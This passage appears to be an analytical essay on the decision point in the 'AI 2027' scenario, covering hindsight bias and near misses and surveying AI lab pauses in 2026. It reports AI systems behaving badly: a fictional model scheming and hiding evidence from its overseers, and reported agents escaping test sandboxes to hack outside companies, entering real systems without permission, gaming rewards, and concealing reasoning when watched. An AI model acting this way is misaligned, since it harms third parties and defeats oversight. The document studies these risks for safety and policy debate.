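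*AI 2027* contains both patterns. The amount of work that would be lost by pulling back rises fairly steadily. In June, research would slow by half without the human researchers, so people still contribute a good deal and could take back some of the work. By September, they can barely follow it. Going back to Agent-3 at that stage might have slowed the company less than its leaders feared. In August, OpenBrain's progress multiplier with Agent-3 was 25, and DeepCent's was 10. OpenBrain could thus have kept some advantage in speed without Agent-4, unless it used that advantage to make the next model safer, as the safety team wanted. By December, senior officials are coming to rely on Agent-5 so heavily that losing it would soon feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend.

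The chance to discover that reversal is necessary disappears much more suddenly than the ability to reverse. Once OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November, Agent-5 makes sure that the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop. People could probably still shut Agent-5 down in December if they tried, but they no longer see any reason to.

Researchers don't yet know which pattern to expect in societies at large. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically compromised as a question for research. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These figures could show a trend, but would not by themselves show when the last chance to change course had passed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)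 describes a mixed pattern, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. People would easily recognise that event, but by then the easier chances to change course would probably have passed.

People might do better to look for kinds of approval that are likely to remove the option of turning back, without trying to measure how much each one limits later choices. Two obvious candidates are allowing an AI system to guard the network it runs on and allowing it to design its own successor, and people can recognise both without a forecast. By this test, OpenBrain should have stopped to think before it gave Agent-4 its cybersecurity work, which was before the memo, the leak and the vote. But the test doesn't cover every way of losing the option to turn back. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, no person approved the theft of Agent-4,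 yet the theft left the President unable to carry out a complete shutdown.

Identifying a stopping point in advance doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop there. In August, American officials and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious turns up. In September, Agent-3 reports something very suspicious, but Agent-4 keeps running. The officials had planned for an AI that obviously went rogue, and after so many false alarms, the new evidence may not have seemed to fit that description.

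Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the October vote depends on some luck. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. Without that evidence there would be no memo to leak, and perhaps no Oversight Committee. OpenBrain's last realistic chance to stop would then be the day it asked Agent-4 to work on the next model. The manager who approved this would think they were giving the company's most important project to its best researcher.

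## Hindsight and the effect of writing two endings

In *AI 2027*, a manager who asked Agent-4 to work on its successor would have no idea that OpenBrain was giving up its last realistic chance to stop. Readers see this easily because they know what happens in 2030. The October vote may also look decisive because readers can look up the result of each choice, which the ten people on the committee can't do. Critics of the scenario rarely raise this objection about hindsight. The case for it comes from how the story was written and from experiments on how people judge outcomes they already know.

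### The ending that came first

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next. Many times, they reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started over. After finishing the race ending, they wrote several versions of a more hopeful one from "roughly the same premises".

A finished story limits where a second ending can begin. If AI 2027 had branched in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-2 secret, it would have needed two versions of most of the year. If it had branched in late December, its characters would have had to outwit Agent-5. An October vote avoids both problems. It also needs little explanation, because two committee members can change their minds while everything else in the story stays the same. Such a vote would be convenient for an author even if nothing like it would occur in real history.

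The order of writing also affects how much seems to depend on the vote. In the slowdown ending, a lot has to go right after the vote. Outside experts join within weeks, isolated copies of Agent-4 fail to agree on a story, rival companies accept terms for giving up their projects, and by January researchers have a training method that produces an aligned model. The scenario includes these events because they lead to human control. But the text divides at the vote, so readers can easily credit the vote with all of them.

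Suppose humans keep control in 10 percent of the futures that follow a vote to continue and in 40 percent of those that follow a vote to slow down. The vote then changes the chance of keeping control by 30 percentage points. That would make it one of the most important votes ever held, but writing one bad ending and one good one makes the difference look like 100 points. An author who picked one future at random from each side would get a bad race ending and a good slowdown ending only 36 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.4). Two bad endings would be more likely, at 54 percent.

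*Review: AI 2027*, in the online magazine Inference, complains that the scenario reads like "a backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity could happen. By the scenario writers' account, this describes the slowdown ending better than the race ending, since only the slowdown ending started from a chosen outcome. They say they had no particular outcome in mind when they wrote the race ending, which came first. However, after one complete draft they knew roughly where the story led, and they wrote all the later drafts with that knowledge. This could have made the events of September and October point more clearly towards the outcome, even if nobody intended it.

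### What people think they would have known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

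Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. The supposed outcome also changed which facts the students considered relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave that outcome too high a probability.

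Readers of *AI 2027* know before the vote that Agent-4 is misaligned. After the vote to continue, the narrator adds, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." To someone who knows this, the noise experiment and the probe alarms look like clues. The committee members see the same alarms but haven't been told that Agent-4 is misaligned, and in the earlier example they could reasonably have put the chance of misalignment at 36 percent or at 75 percent. Fischhoff's results suggest that readers will struggle to imagine how an intelligent person could have arrived at 36 percent.

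Researchers could test this by adapting his design. They could give one group only the two briefings to the committee, give another group the same briefings plus the race ending, and ask both how they would have voted in October. If many more people in the second group voted to slow down, the difference would show how much of how clear the choice seems comes from knowing what follows.

The comparison with Fischhoff's students is limited because they thought they were learning what had really happened. A forecast is written before the events, so its readers know only a fictional outcome, which they may reject. Still, imagined outcomes can also affect expectations. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more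 likely than the other group did. But Carroll and Fischhoff both measured how probable an outcome seemed, not whether people could tell which earlier decision had led to it, so their work supports the objection only indirectly.

Hindsight bias in the strict sense would come later, if an AI disaster occurred. Investigators would go back through the minutes of many meetings, and one of those meetings would probably look like the obvious moment to stop.

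### Why a detailed path seems likely

Details make a story more convincing, although each added detail makes it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), using 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. They asked some for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the others for the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

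The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo, an angry public and nervous White House officials give readers similar reasons for the committee's vote. The prediction that a government committee will vote on whether to slow down the leading AI company might sound far-fetched on its own and quite natural after the leak, even though a forecast that includes the leak has to be right about more things.

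Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem when they discuss a scenario of their own in *Resources for Part II*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that each of an author's choices may seem plausible in isolation, but after a few of them the whole path becomes very unlikely. For example, if ten choices are each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole path has a probability of about 11 percent.

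In Jasmine Sun's interview with him, *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo also accepts that events are extremely unlikely to unfold exactly as in *AI 2027*. To counter false certainty, he wants more scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. He calls the two endings a start and says the group was working on two more branches. A contest for outside scenarios had attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

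Adding branches to a scenario can make people overestimate the probability of every branch, though it should also make any single path seem less inevitable. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' forecasts, reports experiments on this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one, he asked specialists about possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession. After working through detailed scenarios, they tended to give mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers he calls foxes, who were usually better forecasters but found it easy to imagine how almost anything could happen.

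Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found something similar among experts looking back at the Cuban missile crisis. Those who broke down the ways it could have become a war judged war to have been more likely than those who considered war as a single possibility. Writing the slowdown ending could have the same mixed effect. It reminds readers that the race ending isn't inevitable, but it may also lead them to give each ending a 50 percent chance, leaving nothing for futures in which no committee ever votes. A reader can guard against this by including "neither of these" as an option and making the three probabilities add up to 100 percent.

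### What a fixed ending is good for

Some research suggests that starting from a known outcome is useful. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. Certainty made the main difference. When people treated an outcome as certain, they gave more reasons for it, and more of those reasons were specific events that could have led to it. This held even for future events. Researchers use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it were certain.

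The psychologist Gary Klein used the finding to support the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and then explains why. In a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, he wrote that the study showed prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. This overstates the result, because Mitchell and her co-authors counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct.

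There is a good case for the slowdown ending as a way of finding ideas. Because the ending assumes that humans stay in control, AI 2027 had to describe specific means, such as questioning isolated copies of Agent-4 separately. Someone who asked only whether humans might stay in control could have stopped at a vague yes. But people can produce plenty of reasons for a very unlikely outcome, so the ending's detail is not evidence that a vote to slow down would lead to that outcome.

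Kokotajlo says playing events forward also produces ideas. He told Sun that whenever the group reached the wildest parts of 2027, it stopped to run war games and drew on them. In one game, the players had their AI systems design lie detectors that worked on humans. Governments could then check whether foreign leaders were keeping to a treaty, which made a treaty easier to sign. The American president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The detectors were the turning point in that game, but someone watching for a vote on whether to race might have paid little attention to them.

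### Counting the near misses

Historians have a similar problem when they decide which past moments were decisive. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen propose a test in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). A period counts as a critical juncture if it is short compared with how long its effects last, and if people's choices during it are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than choices made before or after it.

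Under this definition, a period still counts as a critical juncture if people seriously considered a feasible alternative at a time of great uncertainty and then rejected it, even if nothing changed. For example, a week in which a government almost fell may have been as critical as one in which a government did fall. Capoccia and Kelemen call these cases "near misses" and argue that scholars who leave them out are confusing an open choice with its result.

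By this test, *AI 2027* has several junctures but branches at only one. Two near misses are the September meetings about suspending Agent-4 and the President's refusal of China's treaty offer in November, when most of the American public supports negotiating. Readers probably remember these less well than the October vote because the scenario doesn't describe what would have happened if the answer had been yes.

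Leaving out near misses also distorts estimates of how likely a slowdown is. Suppose the September meetings, the October vote and the November offer each have an independent 20 percent chance of leading to one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, so a forecaster who considered only the vote would underestimate it by more than half. The three chances are not independent, since by November Agent-5 is influencing the people who decide. Near misses also matter when judging whether people recognise a juncture. Someone who studies only the meetings that changed history will find that the participants often knew what was at stake, but will miss the similar meetings where people carried on as before.

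Capoccia and Kelemen also ask which outcome a period is critical for. In *AI 2027*, the vote largely determines whether humans stay in control, but it matters much less for several other outcomes. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in one ending and April 2028 in the other. Both endings include mass unemployment, armies of robots and a treaty enforced by an AI called Consensus-1. The decisions that mattered for jobs may therefore have come before October.

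### A right ending and a wrong one

In *LessDoom*, a response posted the day after *AI 2027* appeared, the blogger sergey broadly agrees with the scenario's timelines but objects to its two endings. Everyone gets abundance and democracy if people do what the authors think is right, and everyone dies if they do what the authors think is wrong. He expects most readers to ignore the disclaimers and treat this as a policy endorsement. He also thinks the scenario leaves out the main downside of slowing down, which is that a Chinese company becomes more likely to win, and he asks the authors to write that ending too.

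The authors answer the first complaint by saying that neither ending is a recommendation, and their later work supports this. The slowdown ending concentrates computing power in OpenBrain, whereas the plan they do recommend, *AI 2040*, would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. But sergey's reading has some basis, because they do say that slowing down is the better choice at the vote.

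His second complaint is partly mistaken, because America does lose its lead in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain goes from a system that speeds up research 70-fold to one that speeds it up only 20-fold, and by December the Chinese company DeepCent has caught up. America regains the lead because the President has transferred rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. An ending in which those companies fought the transfer in court until spring would have tested the decision to slow down much harder.

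A commenter on sergey's post doubted that slowing down would help China win. The commenter argued that slowing down lets the other side slow down too, and that Chinese leaders have seemed more worried about AI's dangers than American leaders have. The commenter added that an unaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it, so which country wins matters only if the AI is aligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues would probably agree with much of this last point. In their story, DeepCent knows even less about alignment than OpenBrain did in August, so a Chinese victory would probably look much like the race ending.

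Even so, the missing endings affect how people see the choice. Two options that can each turn out well or badly give four possible endings, and *AI 2027* shows two of them. It leaves out a slowdown that ends badly and a decision to continue that turns out fine. The second is impossible in the story because the narrator has established that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the committee doesn't know this, so from its perspective all four are possible. Readers who see only two endings might think the committee is choosing between survival and extinction, when both options are gambles.

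The Inference review calls the governments' behaviour extremely unrealistic, because great powers are frightened by anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, even the belief that one side is about to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, nobody in Washington would be "jubilant" about the chance to beat China, as the committee is in November, and both governments would want to verify what the other's AI systems could do. The reviewer isn't discussing the branch point, but if he is right, the main question in October might be what to tell Beijing, which neither of the committee's options addresses.

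### Whether the hopeful ending is realistic

In his MIRI essay, Max Harms goes further than sergey. He calls the race ending the only realistic path in *AI 2027* and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors did not mean it to be realistic, but suspects he finds it even less plausible than they do. He values the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope, provided readers know it is one.

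He gives several reasons. He expects many alarms about misalignment, all so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. This is close to the objection that nobody would recognise the moment to decide. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment very seriously. He thinks leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight rather than conclude that they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country, so he thinks only a global moratorium would probably work.

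Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and describe it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. They also wanted to provoke more optimistic people, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, into writing down what success would look like. Kokotajlo has also said he hopes the ending helped readers who found the scenario distressing. These are sensible reasons to write a second ending, but they don't support the idea that real events would divide in two.

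If Harms is right, the vote loses most of its importance. If humans kept control in only 12 percent of futures after a vote to slow down, rather than the 40 percent in the earlier example, the vote would change the chance of keeping control by just two percentage points. That would still be worth fighting for when everyone's life is at stake, but other decisions, perhaps made much earlier, would matter more.

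To get better evidence, Harms encourages Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes on how the tabletop exercises ended. These would show how often the players slowed down and how often it helped, though only among people who had come to play a game about AI risk. It would also be useful to ask the players, before they learned how the game ended, which decision they thought had mattered most. If their answers rarely agreed with each other or with the organisers' later view, that would be fairly direct evidence that decision points are hard to recognise at the time.

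### The chief executive's compromise

The chief executive's plan for extra safety training and better monitoring gives the committee in *AI 2027* a third option besides stopping Agent-4 or continuing unchanged. The plan resembles the partial measures that AI companies took in 2026, and committees tend to like this sort of proposal.

Suppose four members most want to stop Agent-4, four most want to continue unchanged, and two most want the compromise. Suppose also that the members on each side prefer the compromise to the other side's choice. The compromise is then the first choice of only two members, but it beats each alternative 6–4. The four who want to continue vote for it over stopping, and the four who want to stop vote for it over continuing unchanged.

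Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the compromise as part of the race ending, where quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. They sort the options by their consequences. If Agent-4 still designs its successor in secret, it makes little difference whether the committee chose the compromise or no change. This is a reasonable way to organise a forecast, and probably the best defence of having only two endings.

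But the committee members can't sort the options this way, because they don't know the consequences. They see a range of precautions, and the two endings lie close together on it. A member could easily regard the first step of the slowdown ending, locking the shared memory, as just better monitoring. In that ending OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts, whereas the race ending leaves about ten alignment researchers inside the project. If the chief executive's plan had included the memory lock and the extra experts, OpenBrain might have gathered the evidence against Agent-4 without anyone voting to slow down. Which ending followed could then have depended on whoever worked out the monitoring details after the meeting.

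## What the pauses and releases of 2026 looked like

In 2026, AI companies repeatedly chose something like the chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027*. After an alarming discovery, they stopped some of their work, improved their monitoring and continued the rest. These choices are the closest available test of the scenario's October vote, because real people had to decide, on imperfect evidence and under commercial pressure, whether to slow work on their most capable systems.

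### A weaker pledge and some quiet pauses

At the start of the year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this if-then commitment in a new version of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

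Transformer went too far in heading its report *The end of voluntary pauses*, because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work voluntarily later in the year. But under the old rule, poor safeguards alone would have raised the question of stopping, whereas under the new one managers also have to judge how far ahead they are. If Max Harms is right that rivals stay within a month or two of each other, they will seldom be far enough ahead for the question to arise.

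Anthropic's staff were meanwhile slowing some of their work without telling the public. In February they undid three days of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and the company took this as a sign that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work. In April they froze all changes to their training environments for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of the environments. Anthropic made both measures public on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

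OpenAI suspended access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. It made this public on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after it had used the failures to write new tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next day OpenAI disclosed an incident that was much harder to overlook. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a test of hacking ability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and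 data, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

OpenAI deactivated the research system, according to its running account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer.

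Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and product work were continuing when the company announced this on 18 August. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The continuing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more, because the company estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

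One of the new rules differs sharply from OpenBrain's practice because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers only single activities and doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to justify continuing the whole programme.

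### Astra's 27 days

While OpenAI was still repairing its defences, it had to decide what to do with a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, define a Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. According to Nolan, OpenAI had pledged to pause development at this level until it could build better controls. An if-then commitment like this should make a decision point recognisable.

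On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before from tests run over the previous few days. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

By 1 September, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system in testing. In another test, it had found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access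 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI can fairly claim that it kept its pledge, since it paused part of the work, built better controls and then resumed. But it judged those controls itself and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was rewriting its safety rules at the time. A commitment of this kind makes developers pause and review their work, but it doesn't bind them to much if they can change the standard during the review.

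The evidence about Astra's behaviour was also weaker than the evidence about its abilities. OpenAI built tests around the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript, says researchers found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. It also says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The worried researchers at OpenBrain are in much the same position with Agent-4.

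OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not do so reliably in internal tests, and the company shelved a public release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The episode shows that a bad test result could stop a release and that one model's good result guarantees little about the next.

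### What Anthropic first made of its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine about 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

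Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this work had resumed with a new system that could block dangerous actions as they happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its guardrails were followed. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong commentary, described the company as pacing its own work while calling for pacing across the whole field.

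In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had been misreading strong evidence in ways that let it carry on. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it had written.

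In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set that the first search had overlooked. One of the clearest warning signs of the year had been in the company's files for seven months without being noticed. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Calls to slow down, and Washington's answer

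On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Axios nevertheless wrote that momentum for a pause or some other way of controlling the pace had reached "a historic tipping point".

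By 12 September Amodei (2026) was calling for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. He also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. On his account, the right moment to slow down depends on both the danger and whether people could use the extra time.

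Other leaders agreed within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right for what he called a critical moment, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported slowing down but said that setting a pace did not mean stopping. He said companies did not have to wait for a law, and that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before large training runs.

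The US government refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said "We can't pause", because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump dismissed the warnings. His adviser David Sacks wrote that companies that really wanted to slow down should do it without asking permission. The *Global Times*, a Beijing newspaper close to the Chinese government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic to hold China back.

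Yet the same administration had already held back some models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government was willing to restrict access to models but not to slow the development of new ones. In *AI 2027* the danger comes from a model in internal use, which release controls would not affect.

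On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The government and the companies reached this agreement without anyone having to decide how fast AI development should go.

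### Eleven days in September and six weeks in winter

By then OpenAI had paused again. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned on 23 October, more than three weeks later, that the pause had ended.

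The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

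Companies kept releasing new products throughout. In early October, Anthropic released another Claude model, and OpenAI and Google launched new services. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* said the week's launches did not look like a pause.

In November attention turned to whether Anthropic might have crossed a threshold without knowing it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company had committed to having extra security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic reported that it had not yet reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible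 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the end of that month Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic said it would wait longer if its safeguards still fell short in January. Its managers therefore have at least a set date on which they must ask whether to keep waiting.

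The AI Futures Project thought the delay would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. He thought the 14-day wait would be more useful, and expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff.

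Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questioned whether outsiders could know that any delay had happened, since Anthropic's own documents were the only source for both the old date and the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the investor risks in its stock market listing papers. The critic accepted that there had probably been some delay, because a false statement in those papers would carry legal risk.

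| Decision | Evidence | Who decided | Options | Outcome | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledge, February | Rivals close behind | Anthropic | Pause whenever safeguards fall short, or only with a clear lead | Pausing now depends on the lead | "The end of voluntary pauses" (Transformer) |
| Training pause, announced 18 August | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Resume, change or hold each workload | Two-week pause; largest run on hold until 28 August | A temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling" (OpenAI) |
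| Astra, 7 August to 3 September | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Hold back, restrict or release in full | Release with restricted hacking functions | "Generational leap" towards AGI (Axios) |
| Training environments, disclosed 31 August | Claude models in real systems without permission | Anthropic | Resume with new monitoring, or hold for manual review | Several weeks' pause; most work resumed | Pacing within one company (Anthropic) |
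| Response to calls for slowing, September | Companies' warnings; Chinese competition | US government | Limits on development, or voluntary measures | No slowdown; voluntary accord | A race to win (ynet, on Trump) |
| Training pause, 20 September | Research model on the internet | OpenAI | Repair first, or train while repairing | 11-day pause | A contained incident (The Tribune) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to stay reliably within scope | OpenAI | Release in October, or hold back | No October release | A response to safety tests (Reuters) |
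| Next base model, November | No incident | Anthropic | Start on time, or improve security first | At least six weeks' delay | The "most treacherous stretch of the journey" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) |

### Clear incidents and an unclear threshold

Most of these cases count against the objection that ambiguous evidence would keep people from realising it was time to decide. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and Anthropic delayed a training run though no incident had prompted it. People at both companies evidently knew they had a decision to make.

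The objection is stronger where the evidence resembles that in *AI 2027*. A company that has been hacked can find traces of the attack, but the speed-up of AI research that drives the scenario shows up only in internal measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. If the models did cross the threshold by mid-July, the public discussion of it began almost four months late.

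Some people who saw a grave danger also did not conclude that their company should stop. Altman said that even a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger may not share Altman's threshold, and his estimate covers the whole field. Still, the two statements suggest that better evidence would not have been enough to make companies stop. Someone can think the risk is far too high and keep working because they expect rivals to carry on anyway.

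### One company at a time

The number of separate decision-makers mattered much more. Each pause covered only one company's work, and when OpenAI slowed down in August, others did not have to follow, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Sacks treated this as an excuse and answered that the companies should simply do it. The pauses partly support him, since two companies did slow some of their work alone, but they chose measures they could bear, which lasted days or weeks.

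The companies learned from each other's incidents more than they coordinated their pauses. Anthropic looked for its own break-ins because OpenAI had admitted to one, and Fortune (2026) noted that both then traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments. As in the earlier example of three companies, shared warning signs made each more willing to halt, but the two partial pauses only overlapped, and the companies had no common rule for when to start or finish.

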